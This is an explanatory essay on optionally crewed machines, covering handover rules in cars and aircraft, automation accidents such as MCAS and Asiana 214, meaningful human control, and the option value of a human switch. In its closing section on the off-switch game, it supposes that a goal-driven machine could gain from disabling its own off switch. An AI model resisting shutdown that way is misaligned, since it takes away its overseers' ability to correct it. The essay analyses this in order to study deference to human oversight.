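# Optionally crewed systems as a hedge against premature trust in autonomy

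## What is an optionally crewed system, and what is it meant to guard against?

An optionally crewed system is a machine with at least two modes, one in which a person controls it and one in which it controls itself. The mode determines who decides what, and when either party has to ask or inform the other. Armed forces use the term for ships and vehicles, but some cars and software now have the same design. In all these fields, people defend the design with much the same argument, that they can use the autonomy now and go back to human control if it proves unreliable.

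One optionally crewed system is a Black Hawk helicopter. At Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022, a test pilot turned a cockpit switch showing the number of pilots aboard from two to zero, then climbed out. According to Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), the helicopter then ran through its pre-flight checklist, started its engines and took off with nobody inside.

The equivalent in cars is a feature for traffic jams. A driver who meets dense traffic on a motorway turns the feature on. The car then does all the driving, and the person behind the wheel may look away. When the traffic clears or a crash blocks the road ahead, the car issues a takeover request, which signals that a person must resume control. The example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines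 the "levels" of self-driving.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs, has a permission setting. In Manual mode, the user reviews every action before it runs. Pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode mid-session. Another available mode lets nearly every action run without asking the user.

### Where the definition stops

A remotely piloted aircraft has no crew on board, but a person still flies it, and operating it takes many people. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the staffing for a typical group of four Predator or Reaper drones at about 49 people to run the missions and another 59 to launch and recover the aircraft. SAE International likewise classes remote driving of a car as driving, not automation. Whether a vehicle is automated is a separate question from where its operator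 sits. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026), the Army's newest test helicopter can fly a mission on its own or under the control of a crew at a ground station.

The definition also excludes machines that only advise. A lane-departure warning does none of the driving and doesn't change the driver's role, so SAE International leaves such systems out of its scheme.

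An emergency stop alone does not make a system optionally crewed, because a person must be able to take over and continue the task. A driverless shuttle with no steering wheel may have a button that makes it pull over, but its passengers can't drive it the rest of the way. Stopping is a good safeguard on a quiet road, but a poor one in an aircraft at a thousand feet.

SAE International has a narrower term, "dual-mode vehicle", for a vehicle that can make complete trips with or without a driver. The traffic-jam car doesn't qualify, because somebody has to drive it to and from the motorway. It is still optionally crewed, because the car drives itself while the feature is running.

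### The levels of driving automation

SAE International classifies driving automation by who does each part of the moment-to-moment driving. This includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing a destination. It also includes the fallback, which is what someone has to do when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback |
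|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Machine does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 4 | Machine, in limited conditions | Machine | Machine |
| 5 | Machine, wherever a typical driver could cope | Machine | Machine |

The person's job changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver supervises the machine and has to catch, without prompting, events on the road that it cannot recognise. At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the machine but must answer a takeover request. SAE International calls the required state "receptivity" and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm. The request has to come early enough for the person to respond, and the car has to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.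 If nobody responds, a Level 3 car may or may not be able to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, by itself, whereas a Level 4 car must always be able to do so.

Manufacturers assign these levels based on what they intended, and no set of tests can establish them. A level describes the job the design gives a person, but not whether people actually do it. Under SAE International's definitions, someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still its fallback user.

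Strictly speaking, a Level 2 car has no machine-controlled mode, since the driver is always considered to be driving. But a driver who stops watching has in practice given the machine control, without any formal handover.

### Premature trust

Premature trust is relying on a machine before there is enough evidence that it is reliable. The usual starting point is Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, which treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The two often go together, but an operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

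Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See add that trust should be discriminating, meaning that it should change when the machine gets much better or worse and differ between functions. A driver might trust a car's lane-keeping, for example, but doubt its parking. This matters for optionally crewed systems because an overall opinion of the machine, even if accurate on average, doesn't help anyone decide when to switch.

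Premature trust is trust that exceeds the evidence, which differs slightly from overtrust, where trust exceeds the machine's true capabilities. Nobody knows those capabilities early in a machine's life. Someone can trust a machine too soon and be lucky that it turns out to be excellent, while someone who follows good evidence can still overtrust because the evidence missed a flaw. Since a hedge is a response to not knowing, it should be judged against the evidence.

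Lee and See open with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots who trusted their autopilot didn't take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite error, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Kraus et al. (2019) say in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver may likewise hold on to the wheel when the automation would have driven more safely.

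### A hedge, or a decision put off

Much of the evidence that a machine is reliable has to come from using it, since serious failures are rare and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. An organisation that waits for this evidence before using the machine may wait a very long time. If it goes ahead without a human mode, it is relying on a guess and has no way back if the guess is wrong. A human mode lets the organisation collect evidence while a person stands by, give the machine more to do as its record grows, and return some or all of the work to people if the record turns bad. For example, a car might continue to drive itself in traffic jams while the driver handles everything else.

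An optionally crewed system also guards against too little trust in autonomy. A cautious buyer who would refuse a car without a steering wheel may accept a self-driving car that has one, and then benefits wherever the machine is the better driver.

The Black Hawk programme seems to have followed this reasoning. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the helicopter, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on the automation for roughly six years before the helicopter first flew with no one aboard. Until then they kept a pilot aboard "just in case", even on flights the helicopter performed entirely by itself, according to Defense News' *For the first time, Black Hawk helicopter flies without anyone aboard* (2022). When the Army took delivery of a later version, DARPA's programme manager (2026) described what the Army was getting as "a solid foundation of technical-risk reduction".

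The rival claim is that the switch merely postpones the decision to trust the machine, and that in the meantime everybody behaves as though the decision had already gone the machine's way. Several things could bring this about:

- A fallback lowers the bar for deployment. People who would never send the machine out alone on the present evidence will send it out with a person in reserve, even if the person does very little.
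- If the machine works nearly all the time, the person gets little practice and has little reason to pay attention. The fallback then weakens just as reliance on the machine grows.
- Uneventful running is evidence about only half of the system. Udinmwen (2026), in *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters*, reports five demonstration flights for the US Army on which the safety pilot never touched the controls. That counts for something as evidence about the helicopter, though five flights is very few. It is no evidence that the pilot would have stepped in at the right moment.
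- A switch comes with no deadline. Unless somebody fixes in advance what record would justify removing the human mode, or withdrawing the automatic one, both can stay indefinitely.

The hedge argument is hard to fault as reasoning about options. Its weakness is the factual assumption that people will switch modes when they should. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) describes aircraft that can "seamlessly transition" between modes, but that claim does not cover whether the pilot will make the switch. The A320's pilots and the Royal Majesty's crew had manual control available the whole time. Lee and See chose those cases because they ended badly, so the cases don't show how often people fail in this way, but they do show that people can have control available and not use it.

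Being able to switch between human and autonomous control gives both militaries and motorists time to decide whether to trust the autonomy, but they also differ in how they use that time. A military test programme employs people to gather evidence and, ideally, reach a verdict. A motorist with a traffic-jam feature has no such programme and will probably judge it by what happens on their commute.

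### Meaningful human control

People working on autonomous weapons had already faced the question of whether an available switch amounts to control. Campaigners and some governments wanted a guarantee of "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, rather than computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The principle was popular, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

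They first argue that a human's presence is not enough for control. A person whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on affects what happens, but has too little information and too few options to control it. Even someone with real influence over the outcome may be psychologically unable to respond properly, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow their positive account from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process behind the decision must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a phobia may fail the first condition, because they see good reason to act but can't, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions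 on machines and the people around them.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. An image classifier shows how a system can fail to track the relevant facts while still giving correct results. It separated wolves from huskies without error, but turned out to rely on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

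The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to be in a position to understand the machine's capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do, nobody meets the condition.

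On this account, a switch isn't necessary for meaningful control, since a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. A switch isn't sufficient either, because the person holding it may not understand the machine. The account doesn't settle whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so people who accept both conditions can still disagree about a particular machine. Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy them.

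But one of its requirements is concrete enough to apply directly. The chain must include people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against bad outcomes. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part when needed.

### Four tests for a switch

That demand breaks down into four questions that anyone can ask about any switch. The exercise probability is the chance that a person who should switch to human control does so in time. It will be low if the answer to any of the four questions is no, even if the other three answers are yes.

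1. Does the person know when to use it? The Royal Majesty's crew had a whole day, and presumably the skill and the authority to steer their own ship. What they lacked was the knowledge that anything was wrong. A Level 3 car deals with this by issuing a request, and SAE International also expects the fallback user to notice obvious faults such as a burst tyre. An error that the machine doesn't detect and the person can't feel gives no cue at all.

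2. Is there time? The Level 3 guarantee is "at least several seconds", plus whatever warning the car can give. A coding agent in Manual mode passes easily, because the action doesn't run until the user has reviewed it.

3. Does the person have the skill? SAE International defines the fallback user as someone qualified and able to drive, which assumes the answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't take it for granted. They suggest new forms of training and licensing to close possible psychological gaps in users, and want training to give people a better understanding of how these systems work and of the risks and responsibilities that come with operating them.

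4. Does the person have the authority and the motive? Some designs withhold authority deliberately. SAE International allows a Level 4 or 5 car to refuse a takeover during the fallback, or to delay one, where a sudden change of driver would make a crash more likely. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems strike a different balance: pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they can overrule it, and there are policies on when they should. Motive is harder to arrange. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a legal duty does little if the person doesn't feel responsible for what the machine does. The everyday incentives may not help either, since an unnecessary takeover costs effort and perhaps some embarrassment, while one that prevents an accident often leaves nothing to show for it.

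## How does control pass between person and machine?

Engineers often describe the switch between person and machine as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. An optionally crewed car needs four states: a person is in control, the machine is in control, the machine has issued a takeover request, or the car has reached or is moving toward a minimal risk condition. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, sets out the events in unusual detail.

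### One journey through four states

When a commuter starts her car, the automation is off, as it has to be at every start, so she is in control. On the motorway she presses a button to turn it on. The button works only if she is in her seat with her belt fastened, the car's sensors show that she is available to drive, the system has passed its self-check, the data recorder is running and the conditions are suitable. The road must also ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. All these requirements are met, so the machine takes control and she starts a film on the car's screen.

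Some miles later, the car detects roadworks and issues a takeover request. The driver's film stops, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel appears with a sound or a vibration. The warning soon gets stronger while the car keeps driving. If she takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road, the system switches off and she is in control again.

If the driver has fallen asleep and doesn't take over, the car waits at least ten seconds and then begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it can safely change lanes and otherwise in its own lane. She can still take over while it slows. Once it has stopped, the system turns itself off, and she can't use it again until she restarts the engine.

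Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a takeover request. After a severe failure, the car may skip the waiting period and begin stopping immediately.

Takeover requests are useful for events known in advance, but not for sudden hazards. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 to stop at the normal braking limit. The request for an exit known in advance must therefore come more than half a kilometre before it. If a load falls off a lorry, the car's sensors have to detect it from only 150 metres away, which is about four seconds of driving at that speed. The car has to respond to the load because the driver may not have looked up by then.

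### The choices behind a switch

In the UN design, either the driver or the machine can start a handover to the driver, but only the driver can give control to the machine, and only by a deliberate act. This suits a hedge because no one relies on the automation by default.

Before the machine takes control, it has to check its own condition. When control passes to the person, the car checks for evidence that they have taken over. Even pressing the off button isn't enough by itself, because the design has to ensure that the driver is steering when the system turns off. Without such a check, there could be a few seconds in which nobody is driving. However, the car may wrongly judge that a driver isn't ready.

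When the driver and the car conflict, the driver's input usually takes precedence. But the car may weaken or ignore an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation's introduction nevertheless states that the driver can "override the system, at any time". In May 2026 the UK proposed changing "override" there to "deactivate", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That wording is closer to the detailed rules, but still not quite right because deactivation may be delayed.

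A car can stop if nobody answers its request to take over, but an autopilot that reaches its limits may disconnect, sometimes with little warning. The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists such disconnections among the common traps of cockpit automation, because the pilot may not know what the aircraft was doing at that moment.

The car has to log each activation, takeover request and switch-off, along with its cause, such as the driver pressing the button or turning the wheel. It also records when it suppressed a driver's input. Each entry includes the time, accurate to within a second, and the software version. Such logs could show how often people answer takeover requests, but they are much less informative about cases in which a person should have stepped in and the car never issued a request.

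### Wheel, brake and accelerator

Drivers usually override a car's automation by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, not by pushing a button. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and other sensors detect pedal input. The threshold for an override has to be high enough that a stray knee doesn't cancel the automation, but low enough that a frightened driver can take over without a struggle.

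The override rules in UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, differ from those for Level 3. The regulation's text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law collection.

| Driver's input | Level 2 car | Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel | Overrides the steering assistance, and must take no more than 50 newtons of force | Overrides the steering above a threshold that depends on force, duration and the driver's attention; normally switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
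| Braking harder than the system | Ends speed assistance until the driver turns it back on | Overrides speed control; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel, otherwise triggers a takeover request |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Overrides speed assistance, which resumes afterwards | May override speed control; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel, otherwise triggers a takeover request |

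Fifty newtons is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, which most adults can manage easily.

The Level 2 rules treat the two pedals differently, probably because drivers use them for different reasons. A driver who brakes may have seen a danger that the car missed, so it would be alarming if the car sped up again by itself. Drivers often press the accelerator just to gain speed briefly, perhaps to clear a merging lorry, and are content with the steering. The steering assistance can therefore stay on, and the speed assistance resumes when the driver releases the accelerator.

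However, the same press can cancel a function the driver still wants. A Tesla driver using Autosteer, the company's lane-keeping feature, can press the accelerator to exceed the feature's speed cap. While the pedal is down, the car won't brake for obstacles it has detected. Tesla presumably treats the press as a sign that the driver has seen what is ahead, but a distracted driver can press the pedal too.

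According to an older Tesla manual, turning the wheel by hand cancels Autosteer but leaves cruise control running until the driver brakes or otherwise cancels it. A driver who swerves around an obstacle may believe they have taken over the whole car when they have taken over only the steering. Level 3 systems avoid some of this confusion because, when one switches off, it must not pass control to another function that keeps the car moving, although emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

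### When the machine takes control from the person

In some aircraft, the machine is the pilot's fallback, rather than the reverse. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval because the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it.

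Pilots tolerate this largely because of the timing. One of the design rules that Air Combat Command lists is that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. A pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so by then, so the lack of a response is good evidence that the pilot needs help. On its first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another pilot it saved, a trainee who had passed out from the force of a turn or similar manoeuvre.

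Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes three quarters of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. The saves are persuasive because it is fairly clear what would have happened to an unconscious pilot in a dive. They are a weaker measure of reliability because they leave out unnecessary activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

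Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, takes control for much longer. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands and shuts down the engines. The inspiration was a 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart after the pilots stopped responding.

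Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet near Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were conscious and could have cancelled it, but they left it on. It announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and landed the plane safely near Denver.

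In its explanation, the operator cited mountains, icing, cloud, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel Autoland and fly the aircraft themselves, giving up help that they wanted.

Garmin had designed Autoland for passengers to activate, and its engineers worried that frantic ones might touch the wrong controls, according to The Air Current. The approved flight manual for the King Air limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The manual doesn't mention that the system can't abandon a landing and try again, which a pilot monitoring it would want to know.

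The assumption that the pilot is incapacitated also affected the safety standard. US and European regulators accepted lower reliability than they demand from the automatic landing systems on airliners, because without a pilot the flight would probably end in a crash. That reasoning is sound for an unconscious crew but less convincing when two capable pilots are deciding whether the machine would do better than they would.

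By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, with only one recorded real-world activation, as Daleo reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed one time in three would still pass a single trial two times out of three. Garmin's testing is much better evidence, but it concentrated on cases where the pilots do nothing.

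### When the switch itself fails

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could take partial control without the pilots knowing it existed. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It worked only while the pilots were flying by hand, when they had most reason to think that they alone were in control.

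On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was wrong and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it back up more than 20 times. He then passed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming, and the aircraft soon dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On older 737s, pilots could stop the automatic trim from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this familiar override while MCAS was acting, because it would have prevented MCAS from working.

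The crew could still take control with a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The override worked, but only if someone recognised that the switches would solve the problem.

Knowing about MCAS wasn't always enough for pilots to keep control, either. Boeing had told airlines about it by March 2019, when the same fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

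In mode confusion, people know about the automation but are wrong about which mode it is in or what that mode does. This is a more ordinary problem than the one with MCAS, where the crews did not know that a function was acting. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion in a 1994 experiment that put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight, with events designed to test their understanding of the flight computer. The pilots could make the computer work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge that could matter in unusual situations with little time. Sarter and Woods later argued that each extra mode gives people more to know and keep track of, especially when the automation can change modes without a direct command.

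Asiana Flight 214 shows how such a change can happen. In July 2013 its Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, from the US accident investigation board, gives the sequence:

1. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster.
2. The target altitude in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb.
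3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. With the levers at idle, the autothrottle, which had been managing the speed, changed to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD it does not control airspeed.
5. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

The aircraft slowed and sank too low to reach the runway safely, and the crew tried to abort the landing too late. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

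When the pilot tried to stop a climb, he unknowingly triggered a handover that made him responsible for the airspeed. He did not have to confirm the handover.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but also blamed the design, arguing that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft fast enough. KQED reported that aviation regulators in the US and Europe had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour. The NTSB put the crew's errors first in its finding of probable cause and listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors.

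That order seems fair for this crew, who had working airspeed displays in front of them. But they weren't alone in misunderstanding this feature of HOLD. A participant in the investigation, writing for Informa Markets, recalls that the captain's ground instructor hadn't understood it either. Four years after the crash, the same writer asked a United Airlines 777 captain about it and got a wrong answer. These are anecdotes, but training had evidently failed to reach some of the people who most needed it.

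### All at once or by degrees

An abrupt handover makes it clear who is in control, and a log can record the moment control passes. But it also gives the person the whole task at once. On Air France Flight 447, for instance, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the startled pilots had to fly by hand.

Control can also pass gradually. After a Level 3 car's automated driving system switches off, UN Regulation 157 lets the car keep giving some steering support, which fades as the driver gets used to steering again. Level 2 cars must likewise withdraw their help gradually after a failure, if it is safe to do so. A gradual handover takes time and requires a machine that still works well enough to help, so it is of little use when the steering motor or the main computer has just failed.

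In shared control, both parties act at the same time. A Level 2 car may let the driver nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, then resume centring itself in the lane. Small corrections are easy, so the driver has less reason to put up with a slightly bad decision by the machine. The driver also keeps some feel for the car. But it can be hard to tell how much of the steering the driver is doing, and the machine's help may hide how little that is.

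Shared control works better when a person can feel what the machine is doing and easily overpower it, as the driver of a Level 2 car should be able to. MCAS was, in effect, shared control without these benefits. The pilots and the software both adjusted the aircraft's pitch, but the pilots had no clear indication of what the software was doing.

One can reasonably argue against sharing control at all. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it leaves fewer chances for errors between person and machine. Splitting control quickly adds combinations. If steering, speed control and obstacle braking can each be on or off independently, a driver has to know which of eight combinations applies.

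Autoland is close to Dietrich's ideal, but the King Air landing shows where it becomes awkward. The pilots would have benefited from a simple compromise in which the machine flew the aircraft and they chose the radio frequency.

That would leave the flight controls entirely with one party, so it would add little risk of confusion about who was flying. Garmin would still have to keep a frightened passenger from accidentally changing the frequency, but that is a much smaller problem than keeping one from touching the controls.

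## When is the option to switch worth its price?

Keeping a choice open has a value that economists can calculate. Their usual example is wild land that its owner could build on now or later. Building would destroy the wild land permanently, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a simple comparison of expected benefits undervalues leaving the land alone, because an owner who waits can still build after learning more. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. According to the OECD, the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, the step is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn more.

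Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a firm is considering building a widget factory, and next year the price of widgets will permanently rise or fall. If the firm builds now, it may be stuck with a factory that loses money. It can avoid that risk by waiting a year and building only if the price has risen.

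Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two approaches measure the same quantity. The option value is the average result of making the best choice in each possible future, minus the expected result of the best choice that someone could make today and never revise. It can't be negative, because people can ignore what they learn. It is zero if they learn nothing by waiting or can no longer act on what they learn.

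Waiting has costs, such as a year of lost profit. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that an investor should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would bring.

Designing the crew out of a machine is a little like building on undeveloped land, because both are expensive to reverse. But the landowner learns more over time whether or not she builds, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Evidence about autonomy comes largely from using it, so waiting is worth less than in the land example, and trying the machine while keeping the ability to crew it is worth more. That ability can also be lost during the trial as crews disperse and lose practice, a version of the Collingridge dilemma.

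### A worked example

Suppose an owner is choosing between two ferries. The crewed ferry is worth 60 to her. The other, which has no crew and no wheelhouse, is worth 100 if its automation proves reliable and −50 if it doesn't. Based on the evidence so far, the chance that it is reliable is 0.6. The uncrewed ferry's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, so she should choose the crewed one.

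If she could find out whether the automation was reliable and always act on the answer, she would get 100 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4, or 84 on average. The best she can do without that knowledge is 60, so the option value is 24.

To collect it, somebody has to notice that the automation is unreliable and switch. Let q be the exercise probability, the chance that the crew of an optionally crewed ferry takes over in time when it should. The ferry runs itself from the first day. If the automation is unreliable, the owner gets 60 when the crew takes over and −50 when it doesn't. Before the extra cost of having both modes, the ferry's expected value is

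0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (60q − 50(1 − q)) = 40 + 44q.

*Real Options* splits the value of any flexible investment the same way, into what it would earn under passive management and what active management adds. Here the ferry is worth 40 if nobody uses the switch, and people add 44q by using it.

| Exercise probability (q) | Value of running autonomously, if the chance of reliability is 0.6 | Chance of reliability needed to match the crew |
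|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 53.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 75.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 84 | 0 |

The optional ferry breaks even with the crewed one at a q of about 0.45. If the wheelhouse, cabins and training needed for both modes add 10 to the cost, q has to reach 0.68 before the optional ferry is worth buying. An owner who has already spent the 10 can't get it back, so she should ignore it and run the ferry autonomously whenever q is above 0.45.

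Real values of q can be much lower. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate the ferry would be worth 46.

The example favors the switch, partly by assuming that a successful takeover leaves the owner as well off as if the crew had been in control all along. But damage is often the first sign of unreliability. If the ferry loses 20 before the crew takes over, its value falls to 40 + 36q, and the break-even q rises from 0.45 to 0.56.

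It also assumes that the crew never takes over from a reliable machine. Each time that happens, the owner gets 60 instead of 100. If the crew makes this mistake with probability f, the value is 40 + 44q − 24f. A crew that takes over regardless of how the machine is doing has an f equal to its q. The value is then 40 + 20q, which is at most 60, the value of an ordinary crewed ferry. Frequent takeovers are therefore weak evidence that the switch is useful, unless they happen when the machine is unreliable.

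The same calculation shows how much to spend on making the switch work. Suppose better alarms and regular drills would raise q from 0.3 to 0.6. This adds 13.2 to the value of a ferry that will run autonomously either way. But at a q of 0.3, a sensible owner would keep the crew in control, for a value of 60, so the improvement is worth only 6.4 to her. If the improvement costs 8, she should skip it and let the crew steer.

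### How a hedge can cause premature trust

People commit more readily when they have a way back, and they are often right to. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that an option to disinvest (to sell off capacity later) generally raises a firm's incentive to invest. Likewise, a switch lets the ferry's owner try autonomy on weaker evidence. If the crew takes over in half the cases where it should, the switch lowers the probability of reliability she needs from 0.73 to 0.58. So adopting a machine sooner because it has a human mode isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

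The mistake comes from assuming that q is 1. An owner who assumes this expects 100 from a reliable machine and 60 from an unreliable one, so even an unreliable machine seems no worse than having the crew steer throughout. She will therefore use autonomy if there is any chance that the machine is reliable. If q is really 0.3, she should use it only if that chance is above 0.66.

The losses can be large. Suppose that, on the evidence, the automation has only a 0.2 chance of being reliable. An uncrewed ferry would then have an expected value of −20, and hardly anyone would buy it. But an owner of the optional ferry who assumes that the crew will always step in expects 68 from running it autonomously, 8 more than with the crew in control, so she turns the autonomy on. With a q of 0.3, the true expected value of running it autonomously is 6.4, which is 53.6 less than with the crew in control.

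She knew the machine would probably turn out to be unreliable, but she relied on it as heavily as an enthusiast would have, because she was wrong about the switch.

This loss comes entirely from overestimating q. An owner who knows q can keep the crew in control whenever running autonomously is worth less than 60, so the switch never leaves her worse off except for its price. Underestimating q also loses value, but less in this example. At a 0.6 chance of reliability, an owner who wrongly distrusts a perfect crew keeps them steering and misses a gain of 24.

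Unfortunately, quiet crossings tell an owner nothing about q. To measure it, she has to stage failures or wait for real ones.

### The machine's side of the switch

On the ferry, the machine gives up control when the crew takes over. A more capable machine might have an incentive to resist. If its objective is to fetch coffee, for example, it can't do so while switched off, so a plan that disables the off switch may score better than one that leaves it alone, even if no one programmed the machine to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

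The game has a robot, a human and one act that the robot could perform. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the act and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. The human knows whether the act is good but can't write down her preferences in full.

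Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who judges perfectly allows the act only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is an option value in exactly Fisher's sense. It is the average value of the best choice in each case, minus the value of the best single choice the robot could make without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the act is good or bad. Even if the act has a 99% chance of being good, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8.

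Now let the human err with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

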